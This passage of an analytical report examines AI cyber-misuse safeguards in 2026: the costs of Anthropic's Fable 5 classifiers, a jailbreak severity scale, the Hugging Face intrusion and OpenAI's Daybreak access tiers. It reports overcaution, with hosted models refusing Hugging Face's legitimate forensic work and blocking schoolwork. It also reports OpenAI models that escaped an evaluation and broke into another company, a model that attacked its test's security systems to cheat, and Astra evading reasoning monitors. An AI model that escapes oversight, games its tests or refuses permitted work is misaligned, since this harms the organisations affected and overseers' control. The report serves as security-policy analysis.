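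That break-even figure depends heavily on who is using the model. It equals the number of benign requests per malicious one, multiplied by the rise in the share of benign requests blocked and divided by the rise in the share of malicious requests caught. Here, with 1% of requests malicious, that is 99 × 0.08 ÷ 0.09, or 88. It would be 888 if only 0.1% were malicious, and 8 if 10% were. A developer that uses one filter setting for all its customers will therefore be too strict with some groups and too lenient with others.

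Cisco Talos's argument about permissive models implies that the stricter setting is a poor choice at nearly any ratio if attackers can get the same answer elsewhere. But if the model can do something no other public model can, one miss might let an attacker shut down a hospital, which would be far worse than delaying 88 programmers. This difference is lost in an average, because most malicious requests may achieve little while a few do enormous damage.

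Fable 5's fallback to Opus 4.8 reduces the harm of a false refusal. A programmer with an easy question may hardly notice the change of model, but someone investigating a difficult break-in may lose the help they needed. Opus 4.8 also answers attackers, within its own safeguards. The Fable filter therefore withholds only the extra help Fable 5 could give attackers and legitimate users, so its benefits and harms are both greatest on hard problems.

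Both errors matter more when requests are repeated. If each malicious request had an independent one-in-ten chance of getting through, an attacker would need ten attempts on average. With a one-in-a-hundred chance, the attacker would need a hundred. More failed attempts give the developer more chances to notice the attacker and close the account. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 traffic for 30 days partly to detect attacks spread over many requests.

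The same repetition makes a defender's agent more likely to be interrupted. If a job involves 50 benign requests, each with a 2% chance of being blocked, the chance of at least one interruption is 64%. At 10% it is 99.5%. Real blocks tend to cluster in certain kinds of work, so many jobs would run without interruption and others would stop repeatedly. But a block rate that seems tolerable for single questions can make an agent unreliable for long security tasks.

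### What the new classifier cost

Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the other cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Anthropic also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of the US Commerce Department that tests AI models, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

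The 99% figure covers one known technique, so it is weak evidence of how often the classifier stops malicious requests in general. An attacker who knows that a method no longer works will try a different one. The 99% in the invented example is different because it covered all malicious requests.

Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would flag more benign requests during routine coding and debugging, but gave no number. Three days after the model's return, the Russian news report *Ждали прорыва — получили цензуру. «Восставшая из пепла» Claude Fable 5 разочаровала пользователей* (Antipov, 2026) described it blocking programmers' requests that posed no real threat. Some users thought Anthropic had made the model itself worse. According to the blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, an outside benchmark firm found within a day that the model was the same but a classifier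 was handing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

If Anthropic was right that the bypass gave attackers nothing new, the fix is hard to justify, because preventing 90 harmless bypasses is not worth interrupting even a few hundred programmers. Closing a known gap before someone develops it into a larger one has some security value, but the main benefit was probably that the government lifted its ban. Developers may conclude that officials notice a bypass much more readily than they notice thousands of false refusals.

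### Judging how serious a bypass is

The dispute was harder to settle because developers and governments had no agreed way to measure the seriousness of a jailbreak. Anthropic, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, began drafting one. It has four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools they already have, including weaker AI models.
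- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could learn of the technique.

The first two criteria describe what an attacker gains, and the other two describe how soon the jailbreak could become a practical problem. In the draft that Anthropic published after Fable 5's return, assessors score each criterion and combine the scores into a Cyber Jailbreak Severity level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it. Assessors can raise the calculated level if the formula seems to understate the danger, for example when no quick fix exists, but they cannot lower it.

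Capability gain matters most, because a score of zero on it ends the assessment at CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software, which became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw would have been serious then, when no other tool could find it, but would score zero today because every vulnerability scanner can detect it.

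Anthropic, which wrote the scale and benefits from a low score, says the bypass that took Fable 5 offline would also have scored zero. The idea behind the scale is still sound, but the baseline depends on what every other developer releases. If one company publishes a powerful model with weak safeguards, bypasses of everyone else's safeguards count as less serious, even though attackers as a whole have become more dangerous.

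The scale also doesn't measure the downsides of fixing a bypass. It can show that one bypass is worse than another, but not whether a fix that blocks thousands more harmless requests is worthwhile. A developer would need to estimate those extra refusals separately and compare them with the harm prevented. Anthropic didn't publish such an estimate for its June fix.

### Newer filters and their error rates

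Anthropic's best-known figure for Fable 5 is that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch. The triggered sessions include correct blocks, and the total includes sessions that had nothing to do with security or biology. If fewer than 5% of sessions touched on those subjects, the classifiers could have flagged all of those sessions and still stayed under 5%.

A small outside test by seconds0 in June measured false positives. It gave 120 harmless multiple-choice questions from a standard academic test to Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Fable 5's safety classifier blocked 43 of them (36%), while Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The classifier blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology but only 11 of 15 on virology, and none in mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. The 36% depends on how many questions came from each subject, and the test provides no evidence about cybersecurity.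 It does show that a filter can block schoolwork more often than a related, more dangerous subject, and changing the threshold alone would not correct that.

Anthropic retrained the biology filter. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reported in August that, in the company's own testing, the update had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%, especially for everyday health and educational questions.

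Cyber false positives took longer to reduce. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, it published the model's results alongside those of Mythos 5.1. Fable scored 5.1 percentage points lower on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. paddo reports that Anthropic attributed the gap to cyber safeguards triggering on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. The two models differ only in their safeguards, so the gap is one of the clearest public measures of how much the filters reduce performance for ordinary users. paddo also reports, citing the system card, that every successful attack in Anthropic's own evaluations ran on the fallback model, so passing a request to an older model can create other risks.

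Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, was a larger step. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2's classifiers blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1's in early testing. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If those two subjects made up nearly all the blocks, roughly three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks would have been about cybersecurity. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

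These figures are relative changes in all blocks, so they don't show what share of defenders' requests Fable 5.2 still refuses. But if Anthropic is right that robustness held steady, it has made the classifier better at telling harmful requests from legitimate ones instead of just loosening it.

In the invented example, the stricter setting blocked 10,890 requests, 990 of them malicious. Cutting all blocks by 60% without missing any more malicious requests would leave 3,366 benign requests blocked, or 3.4% instead of 10%. Compared with the original looser setting, the improved filter would block about 15 more benign requests for each additional malicious one it stopped, whereas the original stricter setting blocked 88. A strict setting would then be worthwhile in many more situations.

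Even a perfect classifier of this kind would refuse some legitimate professionals, because Fable 5.2 blocks penetration testing and exploit generation by policy. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) directs organizations that need help with this work to apply for access to Mythos through the company's verification programmes.

### The pause on general releases

Three weeks after releasing Fable 5.2, Anthropic disclosed that it had stopped launching new frontier models to the public. Its chief executive argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that AI developers need to slow down enough to manage the risks. He attributed the pause to Anthropic's misuse classifiers, which he said were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address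 security*, 2026). The pause will last until the classifiers improve, and it has already delayed some launches.

Amodei announced a separate delay in the same essay, which is easy to confuse with the release pause. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic is putting off the training of its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and alignment. CyberScoop treats the six weeks as a delay in releasing a model. The release pause has no such timetable, and *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) also describes it as a pause on the general release of new advanced models.

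A more capable model can do more damage each time a malicious request gets through, so its filter must miss fewer of them. With the existing classifiers, Anthropic could achieve that only by widening the safety margin again and blocking many more harmless requests, so it has chosen to wait for better classifiers. The pause does not mean that Anthropic thinks Fable 5.2's filters are inadequate for Fable 5.2, which remains on sale.

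Waiting also harms defenders who rely on general releases, because they get no new Anthropic model while competitors may continue to release theirs. Anthropic could still give a new model to selected organizations first, as it did with Mythos Preview, because the pause covers only general release. For everyone else, a delay is less disruptive than June's withdrawal, when companies lost a model they were already using, with no notice.

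Amodei wants legislation that would block the training or release of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match. Such a law would be closer to the process Anthropic asked for in June than an unexplained letter sent on a Friday afternoon. But lawmakers would have to decide how many attacks a filter may miss, and a law that set only that limit would encourage developers to meet it by refusing more defenders. The law would also have to limit false refusals, measured on real security work.

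## Refusals during the Hugging Face investigation

Less than two weeks after Fable 5 came back online, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, suffered a break-in and turned to models run by outside providers to help investigate. Under Anthropic's published rules, Fable 5 should have allowed this kind of work, but Fable and Anthropic's Opus refused much of it. Hugging Face completed the investigation on its own machines with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Security experts have since used the case to argue that defenders need a model that no provider can restrict.

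### How the intrusion came to light

The intruder was active from 9 to 13 July 2026. OpenAI confirmed in a technical report that it was a group of OpenAI models that had broken out of an internal cybersecurity evaluation.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how the company detected the incident. Its monitoring uses language models to separate real warnings from routine noise in system logs. Several signals together pointed to a compromise.

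The alarm came late, though. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the company's longer report, several security tools produced signals during the attack, but nothing connected them in time and the alerts got too low a priority. About 44% of the intruder's actions took place on Saturday 11 July, and the security team cut off the intruder's network access on Monday 13 July. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

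### Reading 17,000 events

The investigators had to make sense of a record of more than 17,000 attacker actions. Spending one minute on each would take an analyst about seven weeks of full-time work. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of the actions had failed, but nobody could know which ones without checking.

Hugging Face gave the whole record to AI agents, which worked on four things:

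- **The timeline.** The team needed the order of events to see how one action led to another. The final reconstruction grouped about 17,600 actions into roughly 6,280 clusters.
- **Indicators of compromise.** These are traces, such as a file or a network address, that defenders can search for on other machines to see whether the same intruder has been there.
- **Credentials.** The agents listed the passwords, tokens and keys that the intruder had touched. This was urgent because a stolen key usually keeps working until someone cancels it.
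- **Real damage.** The agents tried to separate actions that had affected something from decoy activity.

The intruder had disguised much of its traffic. According to noze, GLM-5.2 helped the team undo the disguise, and the team then found four times as many credentials in the logs as a plain search had. Relying on the plain search could have left most of the stolen credentials working.

Hugging Face had less success separating real damage from decoys. Rob T. Lee, writing for the SANS Institute, describes a log full of the intruding models' own commentary and code from the test they were taking. Some of that code looked just like rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence on a machine. None of this was planted to mislead investigators, but it had the same effect as a deliberate decoy. Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because it could not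 tell these leftovers from real damage. Lee thinks rebuilding is better than trying to reconstruct an attack from evidence that a model may have made up.

The damage Hugging Face found was fairly narrow. The intruder had reached five datasets holding answers to cybersecurity tests and had read an internal database without changing it. The company found no tampering with the models, datasets and software packages that its customers use. As of late July, no outside forensic team had confirmed these findings.

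Hugging Face says that the agents did in hours what would usually take days. It has not published a comparison, but the estimate is plausible because the agents had a record of the attacker's actions and mainly had to decode and sort it. That is easier than finding an attack among many thousands of ordinary records, which models did badly in Simbian's test of log investigation.

### What the hosted models refused

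Hugging Face first tried frontier models through commercial services. Its first disclosure in July did not name the models, but its longer report of 27 July, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), did. In the passage Forlini quotes, Anthropic's Opus and Fable models "refused a large part of that work". The newsletter Platformer wrote that Hugging Face had been unable to use models from OpenAI or Anthropic, but the published summaries of the longer report name only Anthropic's. The first disclosure referred to "providers" in the plural, so Hugging Face may also have tried another company's model.

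A filter would understandably react to logs full of real attack commands and exploit code, since these look the same whoever sends them. An investigator whose request is blocked cannot reword the logs, as a student might reword a question, without altering the evidence.

Some of the requests would also be useful to an attacker. For example, deobfuscating malicious code produces a readable version, which someone would need to copy the attack. Even so, the safeguards seem to have been too restrictive. According to noze, Hugging Face complained that the safeguards treated analysing an exploit the same as launching one.

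Anthropic's rules for Fable 5 make that distinction and classify this kind of investigation as benign. If a safety classifier blocked the requests, it was wrong by Anthropic's standard. The public accounts don't establish whether the classifiers or the models' refusal training caused most of the refusals.

The stricter classifier that Anthropic introduced on 1 July is an obvious possible cause of the refusals, since Anthropic had warned that it would flag more harmless work. But Hugging Face had trouble with Opus too, and nobody has published a test of the same logs with the older filter. Fable 5's fallback to Opus 4.8 may not have helped the investigators much.

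"A large part" also means that the models did some of the work. Hugging Face has not published how many requests it sent or how many were blocked, so the refusal rate can't be compared with the 12.2% in the student competition.

### What the change of model cost and gained

Cisco Talos states that switching to GLM-5.2 delayed Hugging Face's response. Hugging Face's first disclosure does not mention a delay. According to EconoTimes' *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks*, Hugging Face used the model for the forensic review after its security team had contained the intrusion. If so, the refusals did not give the intruder more time inside its systems.

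Hugging Face had reconstructed the attack by the time it published its first disclosure, three days after the intruder's last action. If the review began after containment, the delay must have been shorter than three days, since the refusals, the switch and the first full analysis all fitted into that time. Even a few hours' delay could have done harm, because the team did not yet know which stolen keys to cancel, though nobody has reported that the intruder came back.

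Running the model in-house also meant that the attack data, including the stolen credentials referred to in the logs, did not have to leave Hugging Face's systems. A company might reasonably choose a local model for this reason even if no hosted model refused its requests.

Hugging Face was also unusually well placed to make the switch. It ran a version of GLM-5.2 that NVIDIA (2026) had quantised, storing the parameters less precisely to save memory. NVIDIA had released this version on 25 June, two weeks before the break-in began, and the licence allows free commercial use.

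Even the compressed version of the model is too large for an ordinary office computer. In the comments under the first disclosure, one reader worried that small organizations would be helpless without an expensive eight-processor server, and another replied that four of NVIDIA's small desktop machines would be enough. The cheaper setup might load the model but would probably take much longer to process thousands of events.

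As a compromise, a small team could rent suitable hardware during an incident, run an open-weight model on it, and pay only for the time used. This would avoid the filters of a hosted model, but the team's logs would go to machines outside its premises. The team would also need someone who already knew how to set up the model, since that would be hard to learn during a break-in.

GLM-5.2 was probably less capable than the models that refused, given the lag that AISI found in open-weight models. The gap did not matter much for reading this log, because a somewhat weaker model that does the work is more useful than a stronger one that refuses. It could matter a great deal in a search for an unknown flaw, where many open-weight models might find nothing.

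### The case for operational sovereignty

David Bianco, who wrote the Cisco Talos piece, calls the trouble that safeguards cause for legitimate security work the "safety penalty". Security teams face it because few of them can afford to build and run a leading model, so they depend on a handful of providers. Bianco accepts that occasional refusals used to be worth putting up with because hosted models were so much better than open-weight ones at reasoning and writing code. He thinks the newest hosted models have become stricter just as open-weight models have caught up.

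His remedy is operational sovereignty, in which an organization has the final say over what its AI may do. He distinguishes this from data sovereignty, which concerns where data is stored and how it is handled. Even if a company kept all its data in its own country, a provider's filter could stop its investigation.

Bianco suggests that a security team either keep a second model ready for when its main one refuses, or use a main model that does not refuse. He also advises organizations to record how often their models refuse, which takes little effort and is useful even if one disagrees with the rest of his argument. A team can test for refusals before an incident by giving its model the logs from an old one, with the passwords removed, and checking whether the model will read them.

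The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, reached a similar conclusion in an initial post-mortem for security managers, published on 28 July. Writing for the SANS Institute, co-author Lee summed up its advice: "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." An organization that has to ask a provider for permission during an attack depends on how quickly the provider answers. Hugging Face likewise advises companies to vet a capable model and have it running before they need it.

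The withdrawal of Fable 5 in June gives Bianco a further argument, because nobody can switch off a copy that a company has already downloaded. Open-weight models also have political risks, however. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that last year the US Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI companies on a trade blacklist. Blacklisting could make it hard for American firms to get newer versions of those companies' models, even if the old ones kept working.

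Bianco's two options differ in risk. A second model that only reads logs can do little damage because it doesn't need permission to change anything. If the main model never refuses and is connected to live systems, there is one fewer check on an agent that has misunderstood its task. Cisco Talos concedes that safeguards can be welcome for controlling agents. The July break-in is a warning, since the intruding models were running with reduced refusals when they attacked another company's systems. A sensible version of operational sovereignty would therefore give the fallback model a copy of the evidence and no access to anything else.

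### Why Hugging Face still wants safeguards

Hugging Face described the refusals but did not ask providers to drop their safeguards, writing that "This is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". The company earns its money from open-weight models, so it had good reason to argue the opposite, and its restraint deserves some weight.

Its position is also consistent. Loosening the filter on a hosted model loosens it for every user, including attackers, while a company that sets up its own fallback changes only its own options. Defenders can therefore solve much of their problem without making hosted models more dangerous.

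Attackers can also download open-weight models like the one Hugging Face needed to investigate the July break-in at the company. The security company ThreatDown found that the number of new models uploaded to Hugging Face each month with their safeguards removed rose from 75 in July 2025 to a peak of 822 in April 2026. The supply is large, but the count doesn't show how many people use the models, and many of them may be near copies of one another. ThreatDown also says that these models did not cause the July break-in.

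This weakens the case for releasing ever more capable open-weight models, but it is no reason for a defender to avoid GLM-5.2. Z.ai has already published that model, and one more company downloading it does not help any attacker. Releasing a more powerful model in future, however, would give attackers new capabilities on the same day as defenders, and nobody could reverse the release.

The break-in quickly became part of this larger argument. In late July Nvidia set up the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose more than 40 members promised to develop open security tools. Platformer links the group to frustration over the refusals but describes it mostly as a lobbying effort against limits on open models. Nvidia sells processors used to run such models, so it would gain from their spread whether or not they improved security.

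David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, argued that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models do without difficulty. This is hard to dispute for reading logs, because an attacker who can run GLM-5.2 is not hindered when American models refuse. The argument does not apply to tasks that only the strongest closed models can do. His complaint was also partly about his own government, because the Trump administration had, according to Platformer, made companies limit their models' cyber capabilities as a condition of releasing them.

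### The providers' response

Hugging Face said in July that it was sharing its experience with the providers. Forlini reported that the models were Anthropic's but included no reply from Anthropic about the refusals. The remedies in OpenAI's report address the company's own part in the break-in, such as better isolation of its research systems and closer monitoring of its models.

Anthropic has since changed its filters, and Fable 5.2 may well read logs that Fable 5 would not. Hugging Face could test this by removing the credentials from July's record and giving it to the new model. The result would be more informative than an average over all requests because it would show how the filter handles a real investigation.

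### The OpenCode breach

OpenCode, another company that depends on AI models, makes an open-source coding agent and runs an online platform called OpenCode Console. On 17 October 2026, it announced that attackers had got into an older system overnight and affected 1.4% of Console users, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenCode Breach Hits 1.4% of Console Users* (2026), which relays a report by the technology news site TechCrunch.

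Some users had stored API keys there, which let a program use an AI service and bill the owner's account. Developers soon reported spending alerts and unauthorized charges. OpenCode connected the breach to distillation, the training of one model on another's answers, because attackers can use stolen keys to collect those answers in bulk. Critics replied that the company had not shown what the attackers wanted the keys for. Co-founder Dax Raad said the coding agent itself was unaffected because its users' keys never reach the company.

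The statements that Bot Mutiny quotes are about the stolen keys. They do not mention any model refusing to help with the investigation, so they cannot confirm that OpenCode met the same obstacle as Hugging Face.

The breach strengthens the case for analysing some incidents in-house, because sending logs that contain customers' keys to an outside service exposes the keys a second time. It also shows a difficulty with giving trusted defenders a less restricted model. If the provider checks only the key, a thief who steals a defender's key may get the less restricted model too.

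## OpenAI's Daybreak and what each access level allows

Since February 2026, OpenAI has offered verified defenders accounts with fewer safeguards through a programme first called Trusted Access for Cyber and now called Daybreak. Members get different amounts of extra help depending on their tier. In August, OpenAI tested its models on a set of advanced security requests. Its main model completed 2.0% of them for members of the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, while a specialized model in the upper tier, Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. Individuals can apply only for Blue.

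### From Trusted Access to Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February as a pilot, alongside a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals could verify their identity to have fewer requests blocked, and security teams could ask for an invitation to use a more permissive model. The rules still prohibited stealing data, creating malware and testing systems without permission. OpenAI also committed $10 million in usage credits to teams with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

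The first specialized model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, followed in April. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes it as a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer requests and can analyse compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI limited it to vetted security companies, organizations and researchers. It also gave the model to two government testing bodies, AISI in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States, to examine its abilities and safeguards.

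OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber in May as a preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. In June, according to TestingCatalog, it put the full version into limited release and started a partner programme for security companies. On 10 August it reorganized everything into Blue and Red and added GPT-5.6-Cyber to Red. It released GPT-6 Cyber, the newest in the series, on 5 November.

### Two ways to loosen a model

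OpenAI can relax the safety classifiers around a model, or it can train the model to refuse less. Relaxing the classifiers is simpler because everyone can keep using the same model and OpenAI only changes the screening for each account. Retraining creates a separate model, which OpenAI has to restrict to approved users.

Blue relaxes the classifiers, but most existing safeguards still apply to its members, according to OpenAI's help page. OpenAI's August announcement, *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), slightly overstates the change when it says that Blue removes the system-level safeguards from GPT-5.6 Sol. The model also keeps its own refusal training, so it will still decline to run a penetration test against a live system. Red adds the models that OpenAI has retrained.

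OpenAI measured the difference with requests about combining exploits, getting around logins and gaining higher privileges on a machine.

| Model | Access | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Relaxing the classifiers made almost no difference on this test, because the model itself refused nearly everything. But the test consists of requests meant for Red, so it doesn't measure how well Blue serves its own members. They mostly want to review code, analyse malware or investigate break-ins, and the announcement gives no refusal rate for that work. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio told Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* that Blue closes the gap that kept Hugging Face's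 investigators from using frontier models. He may well be right, since OpenAI lists incident response among Blue's uses, but a test on real attack logs would be better evidence. A team would also need to be approved for Blue before a break-in to use it in the investigation.

A model that refuses less can still be worse at some tasks. OpenAI's results contradict Infosecurity Magazine's report that GPT-5.6-Cyber beat the company's other models at every task. The specialized model was better at turning known flaws into exploits on the ExploitGym test, but it did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol at searching a codebase and reporting what it found. OpenAI attributes this partly to shorter, less detailed reports. Sol also did best on a harder exploit test with the standard limit on the number of steps. A team that mainly reviews its own code therefore loses little by staying on Blue.

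It is less clear what remains blocked in Red. In May OpenAI listed credential theft, hiding from detection, deploying malware and attacking other people's systems among the activities its safeguards would continue to block. One of its August examples is a request for a program that accesses protected login data stored on a Mac. GPT-5.6-Cyber supplied it, and the other three configurations refused. Running such a program is theft unless it is a legitimate test on the tester's own computer, so the block on credential theft now depends on knowing whose computer it is.

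OpenAI still reserves the right to block Red members' requests that look abusive or too ambiguous, and its troubleshooting page says system-level blocks and model refusals can continue after approval. Members must also accept a policy against dual-use work done maliciously, without permission or beyond the permission they have. OpenAI can close an account for breaking the policy, but the policy doesn't give the model a way to identify which requests break it.

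### One request at three levels of access

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) contains the clearest public illustration of the levels, though it predates the Blue and Red names. It shows what happened in May when users with different access made the same requests about a published flaw in widely used web software.

| Request | GPT-5.5, standard access | GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | GPT-5.5-Cyber |
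|---|---|---|---|
| Write a proof of concept for the flaw and document it | Blocked or refused | Fulfilled | Not shown |
| Try it on a live system at a named address | Not shown | Refused | Fulfilled |

With standard access, a classifier might flag and block the chat. If the request got through, the model declined to write the exploit but offered to help find affected software and document the repair. For a verified defender, GPT-5.5 built a deliberately vulnerable test server and a proof of concept that worked against it, then offered to add a repaired version for comparison.

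OpenAI introduces this as a request to validate a repair in an authorized environment, but the request mentions neither. The answer changed only because of the account. That seems reasonable for a test on a private copy, because the test harms nobody and a verified professional is more likely than a stranger to have a good reason for it.

The live test is harder to justify. With Trusted Access, GPT-5.5 refused and offered to help check whether the user's own systems were exposed. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a program to run the attack against the named address, which was a placeholder. The success it reported came from the local test server, so the example shows a model preparing an attack on a live system but not breaking into one.

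The published exchange contains no evidence that the user has permission to target the site. The user doesn't claim to own the address, and the model doesn't ask for a contract or proof that the user controls the site. Approval for the most permissive model is evidence that the user is a security professional, but the request would look the same whether the site belonged to a client or a victim. OpenAI might have checked the target in some way the example doesn't show. In the same post, it acknowledges that wider access will require more confidence about which systems members target and whether the work is authorized.

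OpenAI now gives new business customers a version of the proof-of-concept request to check that their access works. *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a local test as one possible outcome and warns that the model may still refuse. Customers therefore can't tell from one refusal whether they set up their account wrongly or reached a limit OpenAI intended.

### Astra's delay and release

In early August OpenAI announced that it was delaying its next model, Astra. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reported that Astra had reached critical hacking abilities in safety testing. OpenAI later said that at the time it had assessed only that Astra might reach the Critical level. It confirmed the rating on 1 September.

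A model is rated Critical if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

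OpenAI was also worried about what the model might do without a malicious user. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks to better isolate and monitor its systems. It held back one large training run until 28 August.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of Daybreak organizations received it first, and paying ChatGPT customers and developers were due to follow within days. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that at launch the model would help with defensive tasks such as secure code review but not with creating exploits. Only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber abilities.

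The safeguards include stronger refusal training and classifiers that take earlier conversations into account. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the company trained Astra to refuse more kinds of dual-use requests from accounts flagged as high risk. A single model can therefore be stricter with some users than with others. The same method could in principle make it more lenient with trusted users, but OpenAI doesn't explain how Red reduces Astra's refusals.

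Another layer monitors the model instead of the user. Whenever Astra uses tools, classifiers check its written reasoning and actions and stop anything that looks unauthorized. To test whether this was needed, OpenAI used very hard exploit tasks in which the model could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

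That is encouraging, but Astra is also better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and it sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to. Monitors that rely on reading a model's reasoning are less effective against a model that can do this, even if it has so far done so only when told to.

These checks can also disrupt defenders' work. OpenAI expected Astra to interrupt legitimate security work more than the company ultimately wants. If the monitor stops a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue. A task that another program runs through the API stops without that option, so an automated defence would need a person ready to take over.

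### What members can use now

OpenAI planned to extend Astra's advanced abilities to Blue after the first testers got them. The company is still working on that extension, according to its help page, which already covers the GPT-6.2 models launched in November.

| | Standard | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | No application needed | Individuals and organizations | Organizations |
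| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | All approved organizations |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Separate approval |

Blue members must therefore choose between an older or less capable model that refuses fewer requests and a newer one that has the same restrictions for them as for any other customer. This choice probably matters less for reading logs than for finding difficult flaws, as with Hugging Face's switch to GLM-5.2.

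After approval, an administrator must still enable the access for particular people or projects, and a Codex user who signs in through ChatGPT must then turn on Daybreak before making a request. This is a sensible design because it lets a security engineer's ordinary programming continue under the usual safeguards.

GPT-6 Cyber is the most restricted model. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI began with a small number of approved customers because of fears that the model could make attacks much more powerful in the wrong hands. The model is a version of Astra. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company trained it to stay within the scope that researchers set, which should make the agent less likely to move from an approved machine to somebody else's. But the user sets the scope, so a dishonest user could include someone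 else's system, and the agent could attack it while staying in scope.

### Members admitted and flaws fixed

In April, OpenAI announced that it was expanding the programme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams, which was the planned size rather than a count of members. The August announcement has no membership figure, so outsiders can't tell how many applicants OpenAI accepted or turned away.

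The figures for flaws are more detailed, though they all come from OpenAI. By April, its code-scanning tool Codex Security had helped fix more than 3,000 critical and high-severity flaws. In August, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber had found two previously unknown flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, and that Google had fixed the vulnerability reported to it. The model had also found over 400 flaws in an operating system's core, at least five in a mobile operating system and three critical ones in a database. OpenAI was still working with others to report and repair those.

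Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber produced evidence for 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated high severity, and that Mozilla soon began releasing fixes. In a separate test, the model reproduced 1,724 Linux flaws and wrote working exploits for 948 of them, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol using the same supporting software.

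These results show that the models can help with repairs, but not how much the access programme has contributed. Codex Security is a separate product, and OpenAI's own researchers did much of the work with the specialized models. The most useful measure of the programme's contribution would be the number of flaws members fixed after the standard model refused to help.

Part of the improvement also comes from the underlying model. GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, while GPT-5.6-Cyber scored 32.1%. Android Central reports 42.4% for the general GPT-6 Astra. If OpenAI tested all three in the same way, the newer general model accounted for more of the gain than the extra cyber training.

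### Who gets to defend themselves

OpenAI made its main argument for broad access in April, a week after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected organizations. It argued that the danger of a cyber model depends on who uses it and how, as well as on what it can do. On this view, a developer that can verify its users can give strong tools to many defenders without giving them to everyone. OpenAI wanted to use clear, objective criteria such as identity checks, and to automate them over time, so that staff would not have to decide which defenders deserved help.

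Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, was blunter in Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*: "No one should be in the business of picking winners and losers". The argument is strongest for small organizations. A town council would never be included in a list of the 40 companies whose software matters most, but its one security engineer can use a passport to verify their identity.

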